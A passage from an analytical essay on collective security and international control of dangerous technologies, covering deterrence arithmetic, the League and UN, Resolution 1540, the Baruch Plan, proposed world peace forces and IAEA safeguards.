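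Mearsheimer doubts that governments would keep such a commitment. Governments have friends they would not attack. He finds it difficult to imagine the United States using force against Britain or Israel, even if other countries called them aggressors. Parliaments want to debate a war before joining it, and many governments would rather contain a local conflict than turn it into a general one. His main objection is that collective security depends on trust, because a state that gives up its alliances is in serious danger if the others break their promise. Prudent governments therefore keep their allies, which gives everyone else another reason to doubt the promise.

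Some critics go further and say that collective security works only when nobody needs it, because it requires every state to be peaceful. Mearsheimer rejects this as unfair, since the theory requires only that most states are peaceful and exists to deal with the rest. Claude was sympathetic to the theory, but he wrote in 1992 that he had decided some thirty years earlier that nobody could take its implementation seriously.

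Ruggie (1995), replying to Mearsheimer, pointed out that American policymakers after the Second World War wanted institutions as well as power. They pursued the United Nations, NATO and European unification over the opposition of realists, who expect states to rely on their own strength. This is good evidence that governments see value in institutions, but it doesn't show that they will fight for a country they have no stake in.

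### The free-rider problem

Suppose ten states would each lose 5 units if an aggressor succeeded, and stopping it would take 20 units in total. If all ten share the burden equally, each contributes 2 units to avoid losing 5, a net gain of 3. But if the other nine will act anyway, the tenth can contribute nothing and still avoid the loss. If none of the others will act, it would have to contribute 20 units to avoid losing 5. Either way, it does better by staying out, and so does each of the others. This is the free-rider problem, and it can leave an aggressor unpunished even though all ten states want it stopped.

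The problem goes away if one state has enough at stake. A state that would lose 30 will contribute the whole 20 by itself if it must, and the others can then decide how much to help. Members could also agree to punish those who stay out, but punishment takes resources too, so each may leave it to the others.

Trade sanctions are even more vulnerable to states staying out, because a state that keeps trading can gain the customers that other states have given up, while one that stays out of a war only saves money.

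### How likely must punishment be?

A threat can work without being certain. Let a violator gain $G$ if it goes unpunished and lose $L$ if others punish it. Others detect the violation with probability $p_d$, and having detected it, they respond with probability $p_r$. The chance of punishment is $q = p_d\,p_r$. The violator expects to lose by breaking the rule when

$$(1-q)\,G - q\,L < 0, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p_d\,p_r > \frac{G}{G+L}.$$

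With $G=10$ and $L=40$, the threshold is $10/50 = 0.2$. Punishment needs to be only a little more likely than one in five.

| Chance of detection | Chance of response | Chance of punishment | Violator's expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 9% | +5.5 |
| 100% | 10% | 10% | +5.0 |
| 90% | 25% | 22.5% | −1.25 |
| 45% | 50% | 22.5% | −1.25 |

In this example, inspectors who catch 90% of violations deter no one if governments respond to only one in ten, and even perfect inspectors would not help. Raising the chance of a response to 25% would be enough, and if governments responded half the time, even mediocre inspectors would do. Spending more on detection would be wasted in this example, though it is tempting because detection is a technical problem.

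Harsher punishment could also deter a violator, but with a 9% chance of punishment, $L$ would have to be over 101 instead of 40. Harsh punishments such as war or a total embargo also usually hurt the punishers more, which makes them less likely to respond. The violator acts on its own estimate of these probabilities, so a coalition that would in fact respond won't deter it if the members have backed down the last three times.

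No probability of punishment is high enough to deter a violator who does not fear loss, such as someone who wants to die in the attack. As $L$ falls towards zero, the threshold rises towards 1. A ruler who expects a coup anyway might have an $L$ of only 2, in which case the chance of punishment has to exceed 83%.

Even a sound threat is inadequate when the first breach is irreversible. Suppose punishment is 50% likely, far above the 20% threshold. Among many governments, one may still misjudge its chances or believe that its scientists have hidden the work perfectly. A coalition can reverse an invasion by driving the army back, and the punishment may discourage the next invader, but no punishment can undo the release of an engineered pathogen. A completed weapon may also protect its owner from punishment, so $p_r$ can fall sharply just as the violation succeeds. For such technologies, the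 response has to come before the violator finishes, because a threat of later punishment can only reduce the number of attempts.

### The League of Nations

Article 16 of the League of Nations Covenant treated a member that went to war in breach of its promises as having attacked all the others. The other members had to cut off trade and finance with it immediately. The League's Council could recommend military action but not order it.

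In September 1931, Japanese officers staged an explosion on a railway in Manchuria, in north-eastern China, and Japan's army used it as a pretext to seize the region. Both countries were members of the League. The Council needed unanimity, so Japan could block a resolution calling on it to withdraw. A commission of inquiry took until October 1932 to report. The Assembly adopted the commission's findings against Japan in February 1933, 17 months after the invasion, and Japan announced that it was leaving. The League never applied Article 16 to Japan.

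A faster inquiry would probably not have changed much. The European members were in the Depression and had little at stake in Manchuria. The United States, whose navy and trade mattered most to Japan, had never joined the League. Kissinger (1994), in *Diplomacy*, argues that the League could not work without the United States, Germany and the Soviet Union, and that Japan exposed the League's weakness. No more than one of those three countries took part at any time.

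Abyssinia, now Ethiopia, was a better test because the facts were in so little doubt. Italy invaded on 3 October 1935. Within days the League declared Italy the aggressor, and about fifty members agreed to act. From November they refused to sell Italy arms or certain raw materials, to lend it money, or to buy its goods. But they kept selling it oil, which its army needed for lorries, tanks and planes. Britain also left the Suez Canal open to Italian troopships.

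Britain and France were afraid that an oil embargo would lead to war with Italy, and they wanted Italy on their side against Germany. They could also argue that American companies would supply whatever League members withheld. In February 1936 a League committee of experts estimated that an embargo would take about three and a half months to work, provided that the United States did not increase its sales. Italian troops entered the capital, Addis Ababa, in early May. On the experts' estimate, an embargo that began with the other sanctions in November might have been in time, while one that began in February would have been too late. (Mussolini reportedly told Hitler afterwards that an oil embargo would have forced him out within a week. This was probably an exaggeration.)

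Detection was certain in this case, and members did respond, but they chose a punishment too weak to deter Italy. Italy lost some trade for eight months and kept Abyssinia, so it came out ahead even after being punished. $L$ was therefore negative in the deterrence condition, and no probability of punishment would have been high enough.

The League did better with small disputes. It settled the quarrel between Finland and Sweden over the Åland Islands, and in 1921 its pressure got Greek, Italian and Yugoslav troops out of Albania. Some governments may also have decided against war because they feared the League, though this would leave no trace in the record. But by the mid-1930s any government considering an attack could see that the League had failed to stop Japan in Manchuria and Italy in Abyssinia.

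### The United Nations

The UN Charter gave the Security Council much stronger powers. Under Chapter VII, the Council can declare that a state has broken the peace, order every UN member to impose sanctions, and authorise force. A decision needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes rather than unanimity, but any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it.

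The Council therefore cannot act against any of the five, or against a state that one of them chooses to protect. In February 2022, Russia vetoed a resolution on its invasion of Ukraine the day after the invasion began. The General Assembly, where no state has a veto, condemned the invasion by 141 votes to 5, but it can only recommend action. A respectable argument for the veto is that ordering members to fight a nuclear power could cause a far worse war than the one the order was meant to stop. If so, the founders were right to give up on collective security against the strongest states, but those are also the states most likely to lead in a dangerous new technology.

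The Council has no army either. Article 43 of the Charter called for members to sign agreements placing forces at the Council's disposal. In the late 1940s the five permanent members could not agree on how large these forces should be or what each should contribute. No state has ever signed such an agreement, so the Council can only authorize volunteer states to use force. American Foreign Relations says that the large powers never gave an unconditional commitment or a significant international army.

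Enough states volunteered to defend South Korea in 1950. North Korea invaded on 25 June, and two days later the Security Council recommended that members help to repel the attack. The Soviet Union could have vetoed this, but its delegate was boycotting the Council over its refusal to seat Communist China. Sixteen countries sent combat troops under American command. The United States provided most of the outside forces, since it already had an army in nearby Japan and was determined to stop a Soviet ally from expanding. The coalition saved South Korea, but after it advanced into the North, China entered the war and drove it back. North Korea was no longer the lonely aggressor that Claude described, and the coalition could not defeat both countries. The fighting ended in 1953 near the original border.

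Iraq's invasion of Kuwait on 2 August 1990 met the theory's requirements about as well as any real case could. One state had openly seized the whole of another. Iraq had no great-power protector, because the Cold War was ending and the Soviet Union voted with the United States. Many countries depended on the region's oil. The UN Security Council demanded withdrawal the same day and imposed sanctions within the week. In November it authorised force, and in early 1991 an American-led coalition expelled the Iraqi army in about six weeks. Other governments, chiefly Kuwait, Saudi Arabia, Japan and Germany, covered about $54 billion of the roughly $61 billion the war cost the United States.

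In both wars the United States cared enough to pay most of the cost itself if necessary, which is also how the free-rider problem is solved in the ten-state example. Even if one sees these as American wars, the United Nations' approval had practical value because it helped other governments join and justify paying. This suggests that the Council can enlarge a coalition that a strong state already wants to lead, but cannot create one. *‘Collective Security’ Is on Life Support* (Walt, 2025) describes the concept as under unprecedented strain. Collective security would be even weaker if the United States lost interest in leading.

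The successful response in Kuwait was also slow. More than five months passed between the invasion and the first coalition air strikes. The people living there suffered terribly during the delay, but the coalition could still undo the conquest. A response that slow would be useless against a breakout that took three months.

### Adapting the system to small groups

Collective security was designed to stop states, but by the early 2000s many governments also feared terrorists with weapons of mass destruction. Security Council Report's *November 2022 Monthly Forecast* (2022) explains that the main treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons did not cover individuals and non-state groups. Two new arrangements were meant to fill this gap, one by stopping shipments and the other by making every government police its own territory.

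The first, the Proliferation Security Initiative, grew out of an incident in December 2002, when the Spanish navy stopped the *So San*, a ship carrying North Korean Scud missiles to Yemen. The United States then let the ship go because it had no legal basis for seizing the missiles. President George W. Bush announced the initiative the following May. Its participants promise to stop and search ships and aircraft that they suspect of carrying weapons of mass destruction, missiles or related materials. More than a hundred states have endorsed it. It has no treaty, secretariat or budget, and it gives nobody new powers to board a ship. Participants rely on their own ports and laws, and on the consent of the country where a ship is registered. Panama and Liberia, which register a large share of the world's merchant ships, have signed agreements with the United States to speed up that consent.

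The initiative avoids much of the free-rider problem, because searching a ship in one's own port takes little effort and doesn't require a large coalition. Its best-known success came in October 2003, when Germany and Italy had the *BBC China* diverted to an Italian port and inspectors found centrifuge parts for Libya's nuclear programme. Supporters credit the initiative, but sceptics reply that the intelligence work behind the seizure began before it existed and that the same governments would probably have cooperated anyway. The method suits bulky goods on identifiable ships, but it does little to stop someone carrying a vial in a pocket and nothing to stop software sent over the internet.

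Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in April 2004, goes further because it binds every UN member under Chapter VII, including those that never joined the relevant treaties. States must not help private groups obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and must pass and enforce laws against such groups making, acquiring or using them. They must also account for dangerous materials, protect them physically, and control their borders and exports. In effect, the Council ordered governments to do the lower-level policing that an international body cannot do itself.

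By 2025, 185 states had sent first reports to the 1540 Committee, which the Council set up to follow the resolution, and eight had not. But a report describes a country's laws and controls, and a government can file one without guarding its laboratories. Far fewer states have taken the voluntary steps that follow. The 1540 Committee (2025) counted 48 national action plans and updates, from 39 states. In the period it covered, the committee and its experts visited four states, all by invitation. More than twenty years after the Council made these duties compulsory, the committee's chair told the Council that states had made considerable progress but that full implementation "remains a long-term task", according to a United Nations summary of the meeting.

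The 1540 Committee is short of people. Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026), published before the Council's yearly briefing that March, noted that the committee had no chair and that only six of its nine expert posts were filled, with a comprehensive review due in 2027. The United States gave the briefing in the chair's place. The UK government's *Resolution 1540 remains as important to international security today* says that "unwarranted objections" have kept the experts from attending outreach events. Even so, UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, reports that the committee took part in 26 outreach events between August 2025 and the briefing, and published its first voluntary guide to national export controls.

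This arrangement works as well as it does because most governments gain nothing from letting terrorists have such weapons, so $G$ is already close to zero or below it. Otherwise the deterrence condition would rarely be met, because a government that neglects its duties faces almost no chance of punishment. Many governments lack money, trained inspectors or suitable laws, and for these states assistance is more useful than threats. But a terrorist group needs only one country with poor controls, and average controls across 193 states can improve without any change in that country.

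At the March briefing, China's envoy, Fu Cong, warned that AI, gene editing and synthetic biology could help proliferators, and called for global rules on these technologies. Xinhua's *China calls for global cooperation on non-proliferation* (2026) reports that he also opposed the "abuse of export controls" in the name of national security. The resolution might already cover some AI systems, because its definition of related materials includes technology on national control lists that someone could use to design or produce these weapons. A government could arguably bring a dangerous AI model under the resolution by adding it to its list, but each government decides for itself what to list.

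## Could an international body hold the dangerous technology itself?

Resolution 1540 leaves dangerous materials with governments and requires each to guard its own. A more radical plan is to transfer the technology from countries to an international body. A country without bombers or uranium plants cannot use them in a surprise attack, and a body with its own forces need not wait for countries to volunteer theirs, as the Security Council must. Politicians and campaigners proposed this for aircraft in the 1930s, for atomic energy in 1946 and for nearly all heavy weapons around 1960. The historian Waqar Zaidi (2021), in *Technological Internationalism*, says that serious proposals for peace from the 1920s to the 1940s included such ideas, though a world organisation with its own air force may sound like science fiction.

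### An air police for the League of Nations

In February 1932 the League of Nations opened a disarmament conference in Geneva. Within days the French war minister, André Tardieu, proposed that the League have a permanent police force, and that governments put their bombers, largest warships and heaviest guns at its disposal. France feared a German revival, and a League force would have protected the borders it wanted to keep. Germany wanted the right to the same weapons as its neighbours. Britain and the United States would not promise in advance to fight, and Britain also wanted to keep bombing rebels in places such as Iraq, which it called police work.

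In March 1933 the British prime minister, Ramsay MacDonald, offered a draft treaty that aimed eventually to abolish military aircraft, except for policing outlying regions, if the conference could find a way to supervise civil aviation. The conference never found a way, and Germany walked out that October.

David Davies, a Welsh politician, had proposed a fuller scheme in his book *The Problem of the Twentieth Century* (1930). National armies would keep only the kinds of weapon that existed before 1914, and an international police force would have a monopoly on newer ones, such as bombers and tanks. With these weapons, the force could be much smaller than the armies it might have to fight. In 1932 Davies founded the New Commonwealth Society to campaign for this force and for a tribunal that could settle disputes and revise treaties. Without the tribunal, the force would have defended existing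 borders, and Germany would have seen it as a French army acting in the League's name.

The difficulty with all these schemes was that airliners could be turned into bombers. A large airliner has the range and lifting power to carry bombs, and mechanics can fit bomb racks quickly. If every country gave up its bombers, the country with the most airliners would have the strongest air force outside the League. This was a realistic worry, since the Treaty of Versailles forbade Germany an air force but not an airline, and the Junkers 52, a German passenger plane, flew as a bomber in the Spanish Civil War.

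A limit on the size of airliners would have crippled long-distance travel, so the more ambitious planners wanted the League to own the airlines too. *Technological Internationalism and World Order* describes the most radical British proposals, under which the League would have taken over and run existing airlines as well as air forces. It explains that supporters expected international airlines to bind the world together through trade and communication while the air force enforced collective security. But governments would have had to give up a growing industry to get rid of a weapon.

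Zaidi argues that the British plans reflected national enthusiasm for flying and pride in British air power, and were not simply a response to German aviation or the fear of bombing. Commercial interests shaped the later plans. *Technological Internationalism and World Order* also describes how, during the Second World War, British internationalists wanted a powerful body to manage civil aviation, partly to stop American airlines from spreading around the world, while most of their American counterparts joined the industry in calling for minimal regulation. At a conference in Chicago in 1944, Australia and New Zealand proposed international ownership of the main air routes. The conference rejected the idea and founded ICAO, which sets standards but owns no aircraft.

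By the mid-1930s some supporters of the League were willing to bomb an aggressor on its behalf, but their governments probably would not have agreed. League members that would not stop selling oil to Italy in 1935 were unlikely to bomb Rome. If the League had owned bombers, it would not have had to collect them from its members, but someone would still have had to order their use.

### Why the atomic planners wanted more than inspectors

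After the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, internationalists turned from aircraft to atomic energy. The United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission in January 1946, and the American secretary of state, James Byrnes, appointed a committee to work out what the United States should propose to it. Its leading members were Dean Acheson, who was Byrnes's deputy, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power company. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer led their expert consultants. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) calls the committee's report the most detailed plan for international control produced in the United States.

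The Acheson-Lilienthal report concluded that inspection alone would not work. Reactor fuel and bomb material come from the same mines and go through many of the same plants. If governments ran these plants, inspectors would have to show that a legal plant was diverting a small part of its output. If a plant made 500 kilograms of plutonium a year and inspectors could measure this to within 2%, they could miss 10 kilograms, which is more than the roughly 6 kilograms in the Nagasaki bomb. Inspectors would also need to know as much as the engineers they were checking, and few good scientists would want to spend their careers on inspection. Each country could also build up its legal plants and be close to a bomb on the day it left the treaty.

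International ownership would make inspectors' job easier. If only an international authority may mine uranium or run an enrichment plant, any other mine or plant is a violation whatever its stated purpose, so inspectors would not have to work out the owner's intentions. In the race between prevention and breakout, this would shorten the time needed to decide whether there is a violation, though inspectors would still have to find any secret plant.

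The report therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. It would own all uranium and the other raw materials for bombs, and it would carry out every activity with a military use. It would research both weapons and peaceful uses. Countries could run their own power stations and laboratories under licence. The authority would supply them with fuel it had "denatured" by mixing in another isotope (a variant of the same element), so that the fuel would run a reactor but not readily explode.

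The authority had no army to defend its plants, so it would spread them among several countries. If one country seized the plants on its soil, the others could seize theirs. With four equal shares, the first country to break the agreement would get a quarter of the capacity and a head start only as long as the others took to react. The seizure would also be an unmistakable warning, unlike a secret diversion. But equal plants would not give countries equal chances, because the United States already knew how to turn the material into bombs and would have won any such race in 1946.

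The plan relied heavily on denaturing, which turned out not to work as hoped. The report itself admitted that a skilled country could remove the added isotope with great effort, and other scientists attacked the idea almost as soon as the plan became public. Without denaturing, fuel for ordinary power stations is dangerous, so the authority would have had to own the stations as well. The report also didn't say whether the United Nations would destroy the existing American bombs or keep them. Zaidi and Dafoe think the report was probably vague on purpose, because some supporters wanted to abolish the bombs and others wanted the United Nations to police the world with them.

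### Baruch's plan and Gromyko's reply

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the American plan, largely because Congress and conservatives would accept him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report and rewrote parts of it. He wanted punishment for violators to be immediate and certain, possibly including atomic attack, with no country able to veto decisions on atomic matters. He left mining and refining to private industry and wanted the process to begin with a survey of Soviet resources. Baruch presented the plan to the Atomic Energy Commission in June 1946, and the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, responded with a Soviet plan a few days later.

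| | Acheson-Lilienthal | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the dangerous plants | The international authority, from the mine onwards | The authority, with mining and refining left to private firms | Each country |
| American bombs | Given up in the last stage | Given up in the last stage | Destroyed within three months |
| Punishment | Not specified | Swift and certain, possibly by atomic attack | Set by each country's own laws |
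| Veto | Not addressed | Abolished for atomic matters | Kept |

Baruch's changes look like an attempt to repair collective security by removing the veto for the most dangerous weapon. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought he was wasting his effort. They argued that if a great power broke the treaty and built bombs, the others would have to decide whether to go to war, and a UN vote would neither force them to fight nor stop them. They were right, because abolishing a veto doesn't make governments more likely to respond if they are afraid to.

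Abolishing the veto still looked dangerous to the Soviet Union. The United States and its friends had a majority in the United Nations, and without the veto that majority could legally have authorised an attack on the Soviet Union. Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, expected any controlling organisation to be American in practice. Baruch had told the American public so often that abolishing the veto was essential that he had little room to drop the demand.

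### Who goes first?

The more important dispute was over whether controls or disarmament would come first. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would begin by revealing its uranium deposits and atomic plants, while the United States kept its bombs and continued to make more. If the United States then backed out, it would have a list of Soviet targets. Henry Wallace, the American secretary of commerce, complained that the Soviets had only two cards, American ignorance of their uranium and of their scientific progress, and that the plan required them to show both at the outset. Zaidi and Dafoe describe this as a hidden American veto, because the United States could abort the process early and lose very little.

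The sequence Gromyko proposed had the same defect in reverse. The United States would destroy its bombs within three months, before it could reliably know what the Soviet Union was building. If the Soviets then refused to admit inspectors, the Americans would have lost their advantage and gained nothing.

Rivals can sometimes solve this kind of problem by trading small concessions one at a time, so that neither loses much if the other stops. That was hard to do in 1946. The United States had only about seven bombs that January, so it had reason to keep the number secret, and a country that reveals a hidden plant cannot make it secret again if the deal collapses. Inspection was a problem whatever the timing, because inspectors with enough access to reassure the United States would also have revealed targets for American bombers. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any monitoring scheme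 that would have satisfied the Americans without the Soviets seeing it as a threat to their existence.

According to Zaidi and Dafoe, both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda by the middle of 1946. That December, ten members of the Atomic Energy Commission voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Everyone understood the abstentions as a rejection, because the plan was pointless without the Soviet Union. The Soviets tested their first bomb in August 1949, and the two countries' stockpiles grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

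### Could the two sides have agreed?

Most historians believe Stalin would not have accepted any international control. After Hiroshima he was fully committed to building a bomb, he opposed foreign inspectors on Soviet soil, and he does not seem to have feared an arms race. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin well understood that Truman would not give up his. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the plan failed for several reasons, and that removing any one of them would probably not have saved it.

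Historians disagree about how much the Americans contributed to the outcome and what might have changed it. Some attribute Baruch's demands to his vanity or his wish to limit the risk to the United States. Shane Maddock argues that Baruch designed the plan as an obvious propaganda ploy. Historians also disagree about whether the discovery of Soviet atomic spies did much to harden American policy. Vladislav Zubok has speculated that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating. *Technological Internationalism and World Order* points out that the two famous American plans competed with several others, from groups such as the atomic scientists and the World Federalists.

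Any two rivals would have had the same problem with inspections if one had the weapon and the other relied on secrecy for protection, so the problem did not depend on Stalin's character or Baruch's vanity. Still, it is easy to call any failure inevitable afterwards, and Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge that this is a single case with much thinner evidence from the Soviet side.

American leaders also saw less reason to trade away their bombs because bad information led them to expect a long monopoly and believe they had plenty. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, usually said that the Soviets would need twenty years to build a bomb. Two senior science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. Groves controlled the secrets, so he could win arguments by telling his opponents that they didn't know the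 facts. An American war plan of January 1946 assumed 196 available bombs, about 28 times the real number.

Zaidi and Dafoe still find the episode somewhat encouraging. A plan for a world body to own uranium mines would have sounded absurd in 1939, but in 1946 it became the basis of official American policy. Support came partly from hard-headed officials who wanted to look responsible or to blame the Soviets if the talks failed. Such officials can get a proposal adopted, but they drop it when it becomes inconvenient. Zaidi and Dafoe also suggest looking for allies among officials who are about to retire. Henry Stimson, the American secretary of war, made his most influential appeal for international control at a cabinet meeting just before he left office, when it carried little personal risk.

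Some people wanted to impose control by force. George Eliot, an American military analyst, proposed an ultimatum under which the Soviets would accept the Baruch Plan or the United States would bomb their atomic facilities. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, also called for threatening war. But even with a monopoly on atomic weapons, the United States could not safely force another great power into the scheme. It had 13 bombs at the end of 1947, did not know where many of the targets were, and expected the Soviet army to overrun much of Europe in reply.

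Zaidi and Dafoe list differences between nuclear technology and artificial intelligence that mostly make common ownership harder for AI. Governments controlled nuclear technology in the 1940s, and its economic value was still unclear, so there was little industry to take over. Private companies develop most AI, and businesses already use it around the world. The supply chain for nuclear material is also relatively easy to control. A country gains little from extra nuclear weapons once it can retaliate after any attack, but Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being useful to a government. Proposals for a joint international AI project borrow the idea of common ownership, so they have to address these difficulties.

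### A peace force for a disarmed world

In 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, proposed "general and complete disarmament", in which all countries would give up everything beyond what they needed to keep order at home. Western governments accepted the goal on the condition that, as countries disarmed, a world authority would build up its own military force, until by the end of the third stage of disarmament no state could challenge it. Bloomfield (1963), in his *Foreword* to a journal's special issue, traces this condition to Christian Herter, the American secretary of state, in early 1960. The Kennedy administration included it in its official disarmament plan in September 1961. Bloomfield described the arrangement as limited world government under another name, and suspected that its sponsors had not fully understood what they were proposing.

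Two American lawyers, Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn, had already drafted the details in *World Peace through World Law* (1958). They wanted to rewrite the UN Charter to give the General Assembly weighted voting and the power to tax, and to remove the veto. A professional UN Peace Force of 200,000 to 600,000 volunteers, with a larger reserve, would replace national armies. No more than 3% of its members could come from any one country, and its commanders would come from smaller countries. The force would not normally have nuclear weapons, but a separate UN agency would keep some in case a country turned out to have hidden its own.

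American and Soviet negotiators agreed in September 1961 on a set of principles that included a peace force, but they could not agree on inspection. The Americans wanted inspectors to count the weapons each side still had, because watching a country destroy a hundred missiles does not show how many remain. The Soviets called this spying. They also wanted the peace force to consist of national contingents under a command with equal numbers from the Western, socialist and neutral countries. Such a force could hardly have acted against either superpower. The talks in Geneva produced no treaty on general disarmament, and governments turned to smaller goals, such as the 1963 partial ban on nuclear tests.

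### Schelling on fighting a great power

In *Strategic Problems of an International Armed Force*, Thomas Schelling (1963), an economist who studied deterrence, asked how such a force would fight if it had to. He warned readers not to expect an ideal strategy, since it was hard enough to find one for the United States or the Soviet Union in the familiar armed world. His hardest case was a large industrial country that had disarmed after once having nuclear weapons and was now united in defying the international authority.

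Endtime's *Bullets, Blue Helmets, and the Bomb*, an article from a Christian prophecy ministry alarmed by world government, quotes a later version of Schelling's analysis at length. In the quoted passages, he says the force could use pain, conquest or obstruction against such a country. Pain means damaging the country, perhaps with nuclear weapons, until its government gives in. Conquest means invading and occupying it. Obstruction means bombing or seizing key facilities to prevent or slow its rearmament.

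The force that Clark and Sohn designed would have been far too small to conquer a country like the Soviet Union, which had about 220 million people. Military analysts later drew a rule of thumb from past occupations that an occupier needs 20 soldiers for every 1,000 inhabitants, which would mean over four million soldiers. Clark and Sohn capped their force at 600,000, not counting the reserve. Few countries would agree to disarm and then maintain an international army of several million.

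Coercing a country by inflicting pain would take fewer soldiers than occupying it, but a peacekeeping body would have to threaten to kill large numbers of civilians for what their government had done. Schelling considered alternatives, such as holding citizens of the country hostage, or starting an epidemic and giving the vaccine only to people who cooperated. He conceded that such schemes were mean and would not be acceptable. The exercise is still useful because it shows how few options remain for a force that is too small to occupy a country and unwilling to massacre its people.

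Obstruction seems the most practical of the three. Its aim is limited, and the force could repeat it if the country rebuilt its factories. But the force would have to know where the factories were, so it would depend on the same inspections that the superpowers could not agree on. A country that expected air strikes would also put its most important work underground.

### Where to put it and who gives the orders

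Bloomfield listed command and location among the questions the disarmament plans had left open, and noted that a country might seize a force stationed on its territory. Suppose the force keeps 100 nuclear weapons, ten in each of ten countries. If one host seizes its ten, the force still has nine times as many. But the host is now a nuclear power, and ten bombs may be enough to deter anyone from intervening. Putting all the weapons on a remote island would avoid that danger, but one surprise attack could then destroy them all. It would also put the troops far from the factories they might need to occupy.

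Schelling left the question of command open. In a footnote he wondered whether the political authority would be so distrustful that it appointed several generals to rule on alternate days, as the Roman senate did during Hannibal's invasion. This would make both a coup and a quick response harder, and a country that knew the schedule could choose which general to face.

Planners at an international force's headquarters would also have the awkward job of preparing detailed plans for war against the countries that paid for the force and supplied its officers. Schelling observed that NATO could not openly plan for certain contingencies because the subjects were too sensitive among its members. Clark and Sohn's limit of 3% from any one country would keep the target's own citizens from doing much harm inside the force. The limit would protect the force less if the target had a dozen allies, whose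 citizens could make up another 36%.

### How would it stop a country from rearming?

Countries can destroy their bombs under a disarmament treaty, but their engineers will still know how to make them. In a disarmed world, military strength would depend on how quickly each country could rearm. Suppose that country A could rebuild a few nuclear weapons in 90 days and country B in 100. If both started at once, A would be the only nuclear power for ten days. In a crisis, each would fear that the other had already begun, so both would have a reason to start. First Things (2009) reprints part of a later essay in which Schelling warned that whoever got the first few nuclear weapons in such a world would coerce the others or strike first.

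This is the best argument for giving an international force nuclear weapons of its own. A's ten-day lead over B is worth much less if the force already has fifty bombs. The force also has to act within the 90 days A needs to build its bombs. If inspectors take 30 days to notice, the authority takes 30 to decide and the air strikes take 15, there are 15 days to spare. If A's engineers practise in secret and cut that time to 60 days, A will have its bombs before the strikes are finished, and the authority must decide whether to risk losing several cities to enforce a treaty.

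The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation thinks Schelling exaggerated this danger. It argues that only the United States and Russia could hide enough material to stay close to a weapon, and that a stable political arrangement between them would prevent the panic he feared. In its view, a disarmed world would already have such an arrangement, since the two countries could not have disarmed without one. That may be true when they finish disarming, but the arrangement could break down later. The United States and the Soviet Union were allies in the summer of 1945, but within a year they were negotiating over atomic energy mainly to embarrass each other.

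### The great powers' consent

Around 1960 the United States and the Soviet Union accounted for well over half of the world's military spending. An international force able to defeat either of them would have had to be enormous, unless both countries first disarmed almost completely. Schelling pointed out in 1962 that an international force stronger than any combination of national forces would amount to a world government, even if the treaty called the arrangement disarmament.

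An international body can own dangerous technology more easily if it does not have to defend it against a great power. The Atomic Development Authority would have left the fighting to its members, and a seizure of the technology would have been their warning to act. The International Atomic Energy Agency runs a much more modest version today. Since 2019 it has owned a store of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan, which it can sell to a country whose normal supply has broken down. The fuel is not enriched enough for a bomb, and no great power had to give up anything important to create the store.

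The peace force would have required much more of the great powers, because each would have had to help build something that could defeat it. If a great power could block any action against itself, as the Soviet Union demanded in 1946 and again in the 1960s, the force would be useless against it. If it could not, it would have to trust its survival to a majority of other governments, some of them its enemies. It might accept this if it feared the technology more than it feared them, but the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki did not persuade the United States or the Soviet Union in 1946. A great power might also agree if it expected to control the force, but then its rivals would refuse to join. Great powers are therefore unlikely to create a force strong enough to coerce one of them.

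## How well have arms-control regimes detected violations?

Governments never created the Atomic Development Authority or a peace force, so uranium and plutonium plants stayed under national control. Inspectors therefore had to show that legal plants were not also supplying weapons programmes, which the Acheson-Lilienthal committee had thought they could not do. They have become good at counting what governments show them, but have been much worse at finding hidden programmes. Most of the large ones became known because of a war, a defector or a change of government.

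### How nuclear safeguards work

Countries that join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire any. They also let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) apply safeguards to all the nuclear material they use for peaceful purposes.

The government first declares to the IAEA how much nuclear material it has, where that material is and how each plant is laid out. It must describe a new plant before any material arrives there.

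The plant's operators then keep accounts, much as a bank does. For any period,

$$\text{missing material} = \text{opening stock} + \text{receipts} - \text{shipments} - \text{closing stock}.$$

A plant that starts with 1,000 kg of plutonium, receives 500 kg and ships 480 kg should have 1,020 kg left. If the operators measure only 1,016 kg, 4 kg is unaccounted for. Someone may have taken it, it may have stuck to the inside of the pipes, or the measurements may have been slightly off.

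Inspectors use seals and cameras to monitor nuclear material between visits. They seal a container after measuring its contents, and if the seal is intact at the next visit, they don't have to measure again. Cameras record whether anybody has moved fuel out of a storage pond.

Inspectors compare a plant's records with the government's reports, count and weigh items, and take samples for laboratories to analyse. They also have to expect attempts to deceive them. The IAEA's safeguards glossary lists several methods, including false records, dummy fuel assemblies, and material borrowed from another plant for the inspection.

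Politicians and diplomats make the final judgment of non-compliance. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency report to its director general, who reports to a Board of Governors of 35 member states. If the Board finds that a country has broken its safeguards agreement, it informs the UN Security Council. The process can take years. An Iranian opposition group revealed a secret enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002, and inspectors documented many years of undeclared work in 2003. The Board found Iran in non-compliance only in September 2005, by 22 votes to 1 with 12 abstentions.

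### Eight kilograms and one month

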